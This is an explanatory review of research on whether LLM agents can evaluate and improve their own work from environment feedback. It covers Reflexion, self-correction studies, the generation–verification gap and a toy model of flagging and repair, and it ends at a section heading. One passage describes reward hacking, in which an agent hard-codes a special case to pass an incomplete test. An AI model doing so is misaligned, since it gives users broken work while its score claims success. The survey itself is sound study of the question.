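# Can AI agents judge and improve their own work from environment feedback, without human labels?

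## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a program that continues text. An *agent* is a language model that takes actions in an environment over several steps and receives their results. The environment may be a folder of program code, a website, a computer desktop or a game. *Environment feedback* is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as an observation, an error message, a test result or a score. In *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) treat this feedback as one of the main differences between agents and chatbots. Feedback on a chatbot's errors comes mostly from user complaints, while an agent also receives error signals and rewards from the system it is working on.

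The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment that gives the model its tools, its memory and a loop in which to act. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, operating in an environment.

The claim is that a sufficiently capable agent can use environment feedback to judge and improve its own work without people labelling its answers, and that weaker models may be unable to. It took its present form in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which described agents that write notes on their failures before trying again, and called self-correction an emergent quality of larger models. The evidence since then comes from retry experiments and their controls, benchmarks that run for hours, training runs, comparisons of weaker and stronger models, and reports from working agents. A far more ambitious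 version of the claim appears in a survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), which describes a class of systems that aim at "unbounded self-improvement without human-labeled data". Most of the experiments test only whether an agent's next try goes better than its last.

### One pass through the loop

The loop has six steps: act, observe, judge, diagnose, revise, and retain the lesson. Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that splits a bill evenly, to the cent. The agent writes code that divides the total by the number of people and rounds the result. It runs a test that splits $10 three ways and adds up the shares. The test fails because three shares of $3.33 add up to $9.99.

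The agent concludes that its function is wrong because rounding took a third of a cent from each share, and so a whole cent from the total. It rewrites the function to count in cents. Dividing 1,000 by 3 gives 333 with 1 left over, so one person pays 3.34 and the others pay 3.33. The test passes. The agent then saves a note to count in cents and hand out the remainder when dividing money in later tasks.

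An *attempt* (in games, an episode) is one complete try. A *self-evaluation* is the agent's verdict on whether its work succeeded, and a *reflection* is its written explanation of what went wrong and what to do differently. If the agent had only reread and changed its code, without running anything, that would have been *self-correction without feedback*. The agent gets no new information that way, so a failure there does not show that an agent with a working test would also fail.

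A test can also give the wrong result. If the only test had split ten dollars between two people, the faulty function would have passed, which is a *false pass*. If someone had typed 10.01 as the expected total, the correct function would have failed, which is a *false alarm*. A *sound check* produces neither error. Few real test suites are sound, so Liu and colleagues say the usefulness of execution feedback depends on what the tests cover and whether the reference answers are correct. An incomplete test also allows *gaming the signal*, or reward hacking. The agent could write a special case for ten dollars and three people, which would raise its score but leave every other bill wrong.

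### Four abilities that can fail separately

To improve in this way, an agent has to judge whether it succeeded, locate the error, repair it, and apply what it learned to later work. A final score does not measure these four steps separately. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, starts from the observation that a task's outcome does not explain why the agent failed.

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the abilities separately. It contains 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task, including text adventures, simulated households and web shopping, with the failures annotated. The researchers asked two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, whether each episode contained a failure worth addressing, in which steps it occurred, and what had caused it. Both models answered the yes-or-no question correctly about 94% of the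 time. That figure overstates their ability, because the researchers had selected episodes for the failures they contained, so a model that always answered yes would also have done well. Each model got all three answers right on fewer than 30% of episodes.

A model's ability to judge its own work matters most when no test can check the answer. One way to measure this ability is the *generation–verification gap*, which is how much a model's outputs improve when its own judgments filter or reweight them. If the gap is zero, those judgments don't help in choosing among the model's answers.

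Locating an error is a further task, and it was surprisingly hard for the models of a few years ago. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) marked the first mistake in each of 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple problems, such as putting words in alphabetical order. The best model, GPT-4, identified the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, 52.87% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on four of the five tasks. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to find the error in a student's maths work even when shown the reference solution. For agents, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) separates finding the step that caused a failure from naming the category of failure, and reports that language models working alone often give unreliable or incomplete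 diagnoses.

A model can sometimes correct a mistake that it can't find by itself. Tyen and colleagues restarted a model's reasoning at the marked mistake. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% when the restart came at a random step. A model can also recognise a mistake but fail to correct it. In an informal test in Jang's *Can LLMs Critique and Iterate on Their Own Outputs?* (2023), GPT-4 recognised that its multiplication was wrong but replaced it with another wrong product. Scores can rise even when repair is poor. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), pass rates went up after models reflected on their failures, yet 85% of reflection attempts repeated the original kind of failure.

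In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent's configuration as A = (θ, Σ). Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and Σ is its prompts, memory, tools and control logic, roughly what other researchers call the harness. The configuration doesn't include the agent's working state during a task, which usually vanishes when the task ends. On their definition, an agent has improved itself only if its own activity leads to a lasting change in θ or Σ. Repairing the bill-splitting function therefore improved the agent's work without changing the agent, while saving the note changed the agent by adding to Σ.

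Such a note acts through *in-context learning*, meaning that text in the prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. For example, in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a second model, the reflector, reads recorded episodes marked only as successes or failures, diagnoses what went wrong, and rewrites the agent's instructions for future tasks. The alternative is to change the weights by training on the experience, which takes more compute but has a longer-lasting effect.

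A stored lesson can still fail to help. On text adventures, Huang and colleagues' *BenchTrace* found that most memory methods avoided a known mistake much less often when tested nine unrelated episodes after the lesson than when tested immediately after it. When the lesson came from a different subtask, every method tested scored below an agent with no memory. Part of the problem seems to be how general the lesson is. *ProbeAgent* describes an agent that omits a CSV file after one job and a JSON file after another. Both times the agent does the computation but fails to deliver the output, and a note reading "remember the CSV file" would prevent only the first omission.

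A partly correct reflection may be worse than a plainly wrong one. In the *BenchTrace* experiments, models went on to avoid single-step mistakes in 48.5% of cases where the whole reflection was correct, against 37.3% otherwise. Where the model located the mistake but misidentified its cause, the rate was only about 21%, calculated from the published counts. These are correlations, and both models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, so the results are better evidence that a model can have one of these abilities without the others than of how good current agents are at any of them.

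### What "without human labels" rules out

A *human label* is a person's judgement or answer key that tells the agent whether its output is right. The claim excludes human labels only from the loop in which the agent judges and improves its work. The model may still have learned from human writing, and researchers may still mark the final results against an answer key, as long as nothing from that key reaches the agent or decides which of its attempts counts.

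Signals differ a good deal in how much human input they carry. From least to most:

| Signal | In the bill-splitting task | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | The program prints three shares of 3.33 | No verdict on the output |
| Execution error | The program crashes when the number of people is zero | The rules of the programming language |
| Test the model writes itself | The agent's own check that the shares add up | The task description |
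| Test or grader people wrote beforehand | A company's existing tests for its billing code | A partial definition of success |
| Answer key | The correct shares for this bill | The answer |

Towards the top of the table, people do less and the agent has more to work out. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains agents on the situations their own actions produce, without rewards. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trains an agent to predict how its environment will respond, also for settings where no reward is available. A system can fit two rows at once. One method in *Early Experience* has the agent compare its behaviour with expert demonstrations, which are human input even though nobody grades the agent.

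Tests that the model writes itself have a different weakness. An agent that misunderstands the task may put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test. If it assumes that splitting a bill means rounding each share, it will write a test that expects a bill of 10.00 to split into three shares of 3.33, which add up to only 9.99.

Tests that people wrote beforehand are hard to classify. In SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, Zhu and colleagues describe the original environment as the code and automated unit tests. Nobody inspects each answer, so in one sense there are no human labels, but someone did decide what a correct answer must do. One way to classify a signal is to ask whether it would exist for a new task that nobody had yet solved. A compiler's error messages and a company's existing test suite would, but a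 test that someone wrote after seeing the correct fix would not.

A benchmark's pass/fail signal can be a human label even when software delivers it. The software compares the agent's answer with a stored key and returns "fail" if they don't match. The agent receives this like any other response from the environment, but it contains one bit of information about the answer key. Shinn and colleagues described this kind of comparison as a success signal from the environment in their tests on HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

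Labels disguised as feedback can account for all of a reported gain. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated earlier experiments that used the correct answer to determine when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, one round of revision lowered its accuracy to 38.1%. Using the correct answer had prevented the model from changing answers that were already right. It had also revealed when the model's choice was wrong, which eliminates an option on a multiple-choice test.

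Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that set-ups of this kind are unrealistic and cannot settle any of the main questions about self-correction. This is right about judging, because the answer key does that for the model, but slightly too strong about the other abilities. Some real tasks come with a nearly sound check, and an experiment with an answer key can still show whether a model that is told its answer is wrong can find and fix the error.

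### Three meanings of "capability threshold"

Claiming that weaker models cannot improve from feedback means claiming that a *capability threshold* exists. This term has at least three meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

On one reading, feedback harms models below the threshold. To show this, an experimenter has to run the same tasks with and without the loop and count both the correct answers it spoils and the wrong ones it fixes. In tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues, two rounds of revision without feedback lowered Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62.0% to 36.5% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. The weaker model lost more, but both got worse, so the comparison doesn't show a threshold between them. Tyen and colleagues came closer to measuring a threshold, though only for the ability to find errors. They varied the accuracy of a simulated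 error-finder and held the rest of the model fixed. On most of their tasks, the gains from revision outweighed the losses once the error-finder was right about 60–70% of the time.

A model's general ability may not predict how much feedback harms it. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied what happens when a system interrupts an agent that seems to be failing. Removing the warning text from one kind of intervention improved results for Qwen-3-8B but worsened them for GLM-4.7. A more detailed, model-written critique made MiniMax-M2.1 perform substantially worse. Whether feedback harms a model depends partly on the wording the harness uses and when the feedback arrives.

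On another reading, feedback does nothing for models below the threshold. This is harder to establish than harm, because an average change of zero may hide equal numbers of answers that feedback fixed and answers it broke, and a small experiment may miss a small gain. The feedback must also contain useful information. If a stronger model gains nothing from the same messages on the same tasks, the messages may not contain any.

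The remaining reading of the claim is that feedback helps a model more than other uses of the same amount of computation, such as drawing several independent answers and taking the most common one. A model might gain from feedback and still fail this test. Kamoi and colleagues treat the comparison as a separate research question with its own experimental requirements, and found that studies up to May 2024 often lacked a strong method to compare against. The comparison can reverse a favourable result. When Huang, Chen and colleagues allowed nine responses per problem, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another reached 83.0% on school mathematics, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote reached 88.2%. The threshold for passing also rises whenever the rival method improves or needs less computation.

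Whichever meaning is used, testing the claim requires comparing models of different ability on the same tasks and in the same harness. An experiment on one model can show whether feedback helped or hurt that model, but not what level of ability separates the models it helps from those it hurts.

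## Theory: when a second look helps, and why weak models may lose by it

A second look helps most when an agent can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and on some tasks this is far easier than producing a right answer. Solving a sudoku puzzle may require trying many combinations of digits, while checking a finished grid only requires looking for a repeated digit in each row, column and box. Similarly, adding up the three shares from the bill-splitting function takes less skill than writing the function.

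Trivia questions have no such shortcut for checking an answer. Someone who doesn't know the year of a treaty can't check a proposed year without looking it up.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation–verification gap its formal definition. Let G be the model that produces answers and V the model that judges them. J(G) is the average score of G's answers, which is simply its accuracy if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. V gives each answer y to a question x a verdict V(x, y), and a function w turns that verdict into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". This produces a new distribution of answers, G_V, in which the answers V prefers are more common:

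G_V(y | x) ∝ G(y | x) · w(V(x, y))

The gap is the resulting change in the average score:

gap(G, V) = J(G_V) − J(G)

For self-improvement, G and V are the same model. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. If it then judges its own answers and keeps 50, of which 30 are right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 points. If it kept wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap would be negative. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible. In this example, that is 20 points out of 60, or one third.

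They measured both the absolute and the relative gap on models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, drawing 128 answers per question and one verdict per answer. On mathematics problems, the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained nothing or lost accuracy under nearly every way of asking for a verdict, although they could solve some of the problems. When the verdict was a reasoned score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute, but the absolute gap did not. When the verdict was instead the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct", Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.39 points, more than the 72B version's 2.38. The results are therefore better evidence for a trend with scale than for a fixed size below which models cannot sort their own answers.

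The task mattered as much as the model. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41.45% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed this by less than one point. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, the same model started at 8.82% and gained 16.99 points, while the three smaller versions gained essentially nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of checking mathematics but not sudoku, an explanation they admit is mostly after the fact. Researchers also dispute whether such sudden jumps between model sizes are real or an artefact of the metric.

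With the generator held fixed, a stronger verifier produced a larger gap, but a stronger generator paired with the same verifier produced a smaller one, presumably because its remaining errors were harder to spot. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) cite this work in *Position* when they argue that fixed self-improvement loops become less effective once a model's problem-solving outpaces its ability to evaluate itself. That is a danger if only the problem-solving improves, but it didn't happen when the same model did both jobs, since the relative gap then grew with scale.

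### A simple model of flagging and repair

The generation–verification gap describes choosing among finished answers. An agent that revises its work must also fix the answers it rejects, and it may break answers that were already right. The toy model below shows how these effects combine. It is not from a published source, and its numbers are invented.

An agent gets a share *p* of its tasks right on the first try and then reviews every answer. It flags a wrong answer with probability *d* and repairs a flagged wrong answer with probability *c*. It flags a right answer (a false alarm) with probability *f* and breaks a flagged right answer with probability *b*. It leaves unflagged answers unchanged.

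A right answer survives unless the agent both flags and breaks it, so it survives with probability 1 − fb. A wrong answer becomes right with probability dc. Accuracy after one round is therefore

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dc

If the agent keeps going and the four rates stay the same, accuracy settles where repairs and breakages balance. Setting p′ equal to p gives

p* = dc / (dc + fb)

An agent that starts below p* improves, and one that starts above it gets worse.

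| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first try, *p* | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answers flagged, *d* | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Flagged wrong answers repaired, *c* | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Right answers flagged, *f* | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flagged right answers broken, *b* | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy after one round | 0.62 | 0.267 |
| Accuracy after many rounds | 0.667 | 0.143 |
| After one round with a sound check | 0.76 | 0.37 |

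Out of 1,000 tasks, the stronger agent starts with 400 wrong answers, flags 200 of them and repairs 80. It also flags 120 of its 600 right answers and breaks 60 of those, for a net gain of 20. The weaker agent repairs 21 answers and breaks 54, for a net loss of 33. It flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its flags don't help identify the wrong ones.

The weaker agent loses accuracy because it is bad at flagging and repairing. Its low starting accuracy helps, since there are fewer right answers to break. If an agent with the stronger agent's four rates started at 0.75 instead of 0.60, one round would lower its accuracy to 0.725.

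Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, expresses this as a break-even condition: for revision to raise accuracy, the share of wrong answers corrected must exceed the share of right answers corrupted multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy before revision. That multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. Reitich applied the same accounting to the experiment by Huang, Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4 revised its mathematics answers without feedback. One round reduced its right answers from 191 out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, and the published totals don't show how many of those GPT-4 fixed, so it must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones.

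Measurements on other models show how much the effect of revision depends on initial accuracy. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models that revised their answers without feedback. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right ones to wrong. Its accuracy still fell because about 89% of its initial answers were right. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers but changed 19.1% of its right ones to wrong. Its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, though the initial score is very low for this model, so some of the gain may come from answers that the first pass failed to finish or format properly. Across models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions and in 10 of 28 on the mathematics.

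### What a sound check changes

With a sound check, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the formula becomes p′ = p + (1 − p)c, which can't be lower than p. Both agents in the table now improve, the stronger to 0.76 and the weaker to 0.37. The check removes the harm, but the gain is still limited by the agent's ability to repair its errors, so the weaker agent gains less.

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula and tested it. Their software looked up models' claims in scientific databases and returned the correct value whenever a claim failed. For molecular formulas, 22% of the answers were wrong at first. The software flagged 82% of the errors and the models repaired 97% of those, so the formula predicts a remaining error rate of 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. The 97% repair rate is little evidence of skill at repair,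 however, because the feedback included the answer.

Flagging a claim without supplying an answer helped much less. For formation energies, a measure of a material's stability, a second detector flagged claims when repeated samples disagreed. Adding this detector raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 95% where software could extract the values, but accuracy did not improve. After the models redid the flagged answers, only 46% were correct. The detector also flagged 94% of one model's correct answers.

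A check that runs code or consults a database can still be wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026), a study of self-correcting code generation, describes a correct solution to a programming problem that failed tests generated from an unreliable reference program. Polat and colleagues found that a simple database check of one electronic property, the band gap, flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental results. The database's values were calculated with a method that gives systematically lower numbers than experiments do.

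### The blind-retry condition

An agent with a sound check can discard a failed answer and try again from scratch, without working out what went wrong. The chance that this succeeds, measured on the tasks the agent has just failed, is *r*. Unless *c* is higher than *r*, the agent has learned nothing from the content of the feedback and has only used the verdict to decide which answers to keep.

This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the stronger agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on any try. One blind retry of each failed task would then fix 60% of its failures and raise its accuracy to 0.84, compared with 0.76 from revising. By the same reasoning, the weaker agent would reach 0.51 by retrying, compared with 0.37 from revising.

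But real failures tend to gather on hard tasks. Suppose instead that the stronger agent always solves half of its tasks and solves each of the others 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 0.60, but every failure now comes from the hard half, so *r* is only 0.2. Blind retries reach 0.68, so a revised accuracy of 0.76 is evidence that feedback helped. Experimenters therefore have to measure *r* on failed tasks instead of using the agent's overall accuracy.

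A blind retry may also reproduce the same mistake. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) measures this by giving every wrong answer a signature, such as its final number or the failed test's output, and counting how often signatures recur across 24 independent tries. In a control, the model is given its previous response and a general instruction to correct it, but no test result.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether models can correct an answer when told only that it is wrong. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, were told which answers were wrong, and tried again. Each question had four options, so a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would succeed 33.3% of the time. Llama-3.1-405B succeeded 16.8% of the time and Mistral-Large 17.1%. GPT-4o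 was at chance with 33.4%, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet reached 37.2% and DeepSeek-R1 41.3%.

This looks like a capability threshold for using a verdict, but five models on one task are weak evidence. A blind retry often returns the same wrong option, so its success rate *r* may be well below the 33.3% expected from guessing among the remaining options, and even the weaker models may have beaten it. All five models became more accurate overall, partly because they kept at least 97% of the answers the verdict marked as right.

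### Where the assumptions break

For one round on a fixed set of tasks, the flag-and-repair formula follows from arithmetic alone and needs no independence assumption. It needs assumptions when someone uses rates measured on one set of tasks, or in one round, to predict the results of another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already published the many-round version of this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured how often a right answer stayed right (1 − fb in the notation above) and how often a wrong one became right (dc). They used a single round to predict accuracy in the next few, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy for eight models. In their theory, the final accuracy doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, and any model with a perfect verifier eventually reaches 100% accuracy. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses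 a similar mathematical model and calls it "a deliberate coarse-grained abstraction".

Assuming constant rates is unrealistic because it implies that an agent with a sound check will eventually reach 100%. With such a check and a 10% repair rate, the weaker agent would go from 0.30 to about 0.76 in ten rounds. But the easy failures are repaired first, and the agent may have no chance of repairing the rest. Yang and colleagues also showed each model only its latest answer, so nothing accumulated from round to round. An agent that remembers its failures is meant to raise *c* by learning from feedback, so the constant-rate assumption does not fit it.

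The rates can also get worse. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that, over repeated rounds, models become less able to recognise the correct answers still under review. One likely reason is selection, because the model probably finds it hard to judge a correct answer it has already doubted once.

The rates also differ between tasks and inputs. Reitich grouped arithmetic problems by the number of nested steps. When the mix of problems changed, predictions of the new accuracy were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points with a single pair of rates and 3.8 with separate rates for each group. In a programming test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already worked and broke 28 of them. When it also received material written by another model, it broke 100.

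How often a model corrects its errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors by the third round, while a stronger DeepSeek model stopped at 20% after the first. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from setting up the problem wrongly. This seems to contradict the ranking that Tao and colleagues found, but the two results can both be right because a stronger model's errors are a different and often harder set of problems. A fair comparison of *c* would give both models the same wrong answers to repair.

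Finally, an agent's flags may not be independent of its mistakes. *S²R* (2025) found that models asked to check an answer tend to solve the problem again, even when told not to. The check can then repeat the original misunderstanding, as can tests that a model writes itself. On 500 mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's checks of this kind rejected about 67% of wrong answers (*d*) and 13% of right ones (*f*). These averages don't show the systematic errors that the model would approve every time.

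Training can improve *d* and worsen *f* at the same time. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) counted how often a model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, the word followed 73.7% of passages containing an error, up from 47.1%, and 25.4% of passages without one, up from 19.9%.

### Can a model learn anything by judging itself?

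A more basic objection to self-improvement is that a model that only rereads its answer gets no new information, so it is hard to see how the answer could get better. Tao and colleagues argue that revision without external information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer, and is better understood as producing another answer than as correcting the first.

The study compared models with people under the same two-pass procedure. On the mathematical reasoning questions, GPT-4o went from 80.1% to 78.7% and DeepSeek-R1 from 94.8% to 95.3%. The non-expert people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. When the task was to guess a film reviewer's rating from the review, all five models got worse. A more neutral prompt reduced that decline, so part of it came from the instruction to agree or disagree with the earlier rating.

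The objection is logically too strong. A sudoku puzzle's clues already determine its solution, so a solver needs only computation to find it. The 72B model in *Mind the Gap* roughly tripled its sudoku accuracy by filtering its own answers, with no outside help. Tao and colleagues' models could also partly distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones, since they revised wrong answers at least three times as often on the mathematical questions. Their measure of information gain, as they acknowledge, restates the change in accuracy on this task, so it cannot independently prove that improvement was impossible.

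The objection is stronger over repeated rounds. Song and colleagues had models generate answers, filter them and train on those they kept. On school mathematics, the generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for larger and smaller models. The models' answers also became less varied. Given many tries at a problem, the models were less likely than before to get at least one right, possibly because they had filtered out rare correct answers.

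The main reply is that an agent can work from more than its own words. When it runs a program, the output depends on what the program does, which may differ from what the model expected. In a study by Polat and colleagues, database feedback sharply reduced errors in molecular formulas, while criticism without tools changed them by at most one point. On formation energies, criticism without tools fixed 35 answers but made 55 correct ones wrong.

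The amount of new information depends on the feedback. If four options are equally likely, learning that one is wrong provides about 0.4 bits. A program can go wrong in so many ways that learning only that one version failed rules out very little. A message that gives the input, the expected output and the actual output narrows the search much further. Environment feedback can therefore answer the objection, but only if the agent can use the message to fix the program.

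### The introspection-threshold hypothesis

According to a more ambitious theory, self-improvement requires a minimum level of self-knowledge. The theory draws on the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the late 1940s began studying machines that reproduce themselves. His design had a part that builds machines from a description, a part that copies descriptions, and a controller. Given a description of the whole machine, it builds a second machine and attaches a copy of the description, so the second machine can also reproduce. Von Neumann thought there was "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", meaning that each machine makes a simpler one. Above that minimum, machines could make others at least as complex as themselves.

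Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for AI. A system below it accumulates errors and stalls when it tries to improve itself, while each round above it can produce a better system that can go on improving. They think crossing the threshold depends on introspection, which they define as simulating one's own operation well enough to find and correct faults.

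The mathematical part of this starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computation which guarantees that programs can work with their own source code. The paper uses it to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor. It proves that such a program can reach any other source code through a series of changes. Conversely, it proves that within the formal model, any self-contained program with complete control over its own modification must contain a description of itself and a way to interpret it.

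A system that can reach every program won't necessarily find a better one. One of the paper's proofs uses an evaluator that accepts every change and works through the possibilities in order. Another result is that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

The paper extends its results about these programs to language models by analogy. It gives no measure of a model's complexity and no value for the threshold, and it leaves open whether the change would be sudden or gradual. Its conclusion that current models have only "quasi-introspection" comes from a review of other researchers' experiments, and the theorems don't imply it.

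The formal condition is also much stronger than most agents need. An agent can repair a bill-splitting function without a description of its own weights, and a one-line program can print its own source code and do nothing else. The condition concerns how a system is built, so a weak and a strong language model with the same design would either both meet it or both fail it.

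## Experiments in which agents retry with feedback in the prompt

The most direct way to test whether an agent can use feedback is to let it fail, put the feedback in its prompt and let it try again. The model's weights don't change, so any improvement must come from the prompt or the extra tries. This line of work starts with Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion method.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has three roles. An *actor* attempts the task. An *evaluator* scores the attempt, and may be a language model, a hand-written rule or a set of tests. A *reflection model* reads the score, the record of the attempt and any earlier reflections, then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time.

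If the evaluator passes the attempt, the loop ends. Otherwise, the harness adds the new reflection to a memory, resets the environment and starts the actor again with that memory in its prompt. The memory usually holds one to three reflections, because the models of the time accepted only short prompts.

One published example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent types commands and reads descriptions of the results. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, the agent plans to find a mug and then a lamp. It searches the drawers without success, then goes to desk 1, where the environment lists a mug and a desk lamp among other objects. It picks up the mug and now only needs to switch on the lamp, but it leaves to look for one at desk 2, which has none. There it writes that it has found a lamp and tries twice to use it. Both times the environment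 returns "Nothing happens", and the attempt fails.

In its reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also writes that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it will go there first. On the second attempt, the agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug and switches on the lamp, which completes the task.

The order of the search was not the problem, as that reflection claimed, since on the second attempt the agent again took the mug before using the lamp. The reflection was useful because it included the lamp's location, which helped only because the environment had reset to the same room. So a retry can succeed after a poor reflection, and the lesson may be useless in a different room.

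### Reflexion's results and the signals behind them

In ALFWorld, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks at least once within 12 rounds of attempts, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflecting. The environment reports only whether a task is complete, so to detect failure, the researchers added a rule that the agent should stop and reflect if it had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. People wrote this rule and the check for completion, but nobody marked individual attempts.

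Accuracy rose by 20 points on 100 HotPotQA questions, but the success signal there came from the answer key. Such a signal can reveal the answer, as it did in one transcript where the agent was asked whether the musician Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been in more bands. The agent answered Doherty and was told that this was incorrect. On its second try it credited both men with seven bands, yet concluded that Craig had been in more, and was marked correct.

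The programming results come closest to the claim, because the agent writes its own tests. The harness discards tests that aren't valid code, keeps up to six of the rest and runs the program against them. If any fail, the model reflects and rewrites the program. The benchmark's own tests score only the final submission. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions described in words, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On 40 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, it rose from 7.5% to 15.0%, or three more problems.

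| Benchmark | What told the agent it had failed | Result | Human labels in the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | A completion check and a rule about repeated or excessive actions | 130 of 134 tasks | None on individual attempts |
| HotPotQA | Comparison with the stored answer | Up 20 points | Yes |
| HumanEval (Python) | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% to 91.0% | No |
| LeetCode, hard (Python) | Tests the model wrote | 7.5% to 15.0% | No |
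| MBPP (Python) | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% to 77.1% | No |

On MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, the same method lowered accuracy. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to false passes, in which a wrong program passes the tests the agent wrote. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. A false pass ends the loop early, so the agent submits a program it might have repaired.

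This explanation is incomplete. A false pass leaves a wrong program in place, which can prevent a gain but can't lower accuracy below its starting point. On a version of MBPP translated into Rust, another programming language, the false-pass rate was again about 16%, yet accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.4%. Accuracy can fall only if the agent breaks programs that already worked, or if the two runs started from different programs. The published figures suggest that the agent had many chances to break working programs. Of the Python programs for MBPP that failed the agent's own tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

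### Removing the tests or the reflection

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. These are the shares of problems that GPT-4 solved:

| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without self-written tests | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| With self-written tests | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The agent did better only when it had both tests and reflection. Reflection alone made its results worse, because the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked and kept making harmful edits. Adding only tests made no difference, because the agent's rewrites didn't fix the errors the tests caught. This suggests that the agent needed the test results to know when to revise and the written diagnosis to revise well.

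However, each eight-point gap is only four problems out of 50, so it could disappear if a few programs had turned out differently. The result also comes from one model that was strong for its time, and a weaker open model in the same paper gained nothing from the full method.

Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tried 100 requests and stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections were not useful either. They think the task requires more varied exploration than the agent could manage. In ALFWorld, the observations show which actions are possible, while in WebShop a reasonable search may return poor results that give little indication of what to search for instead.

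### Feedback from tests, tools and a game

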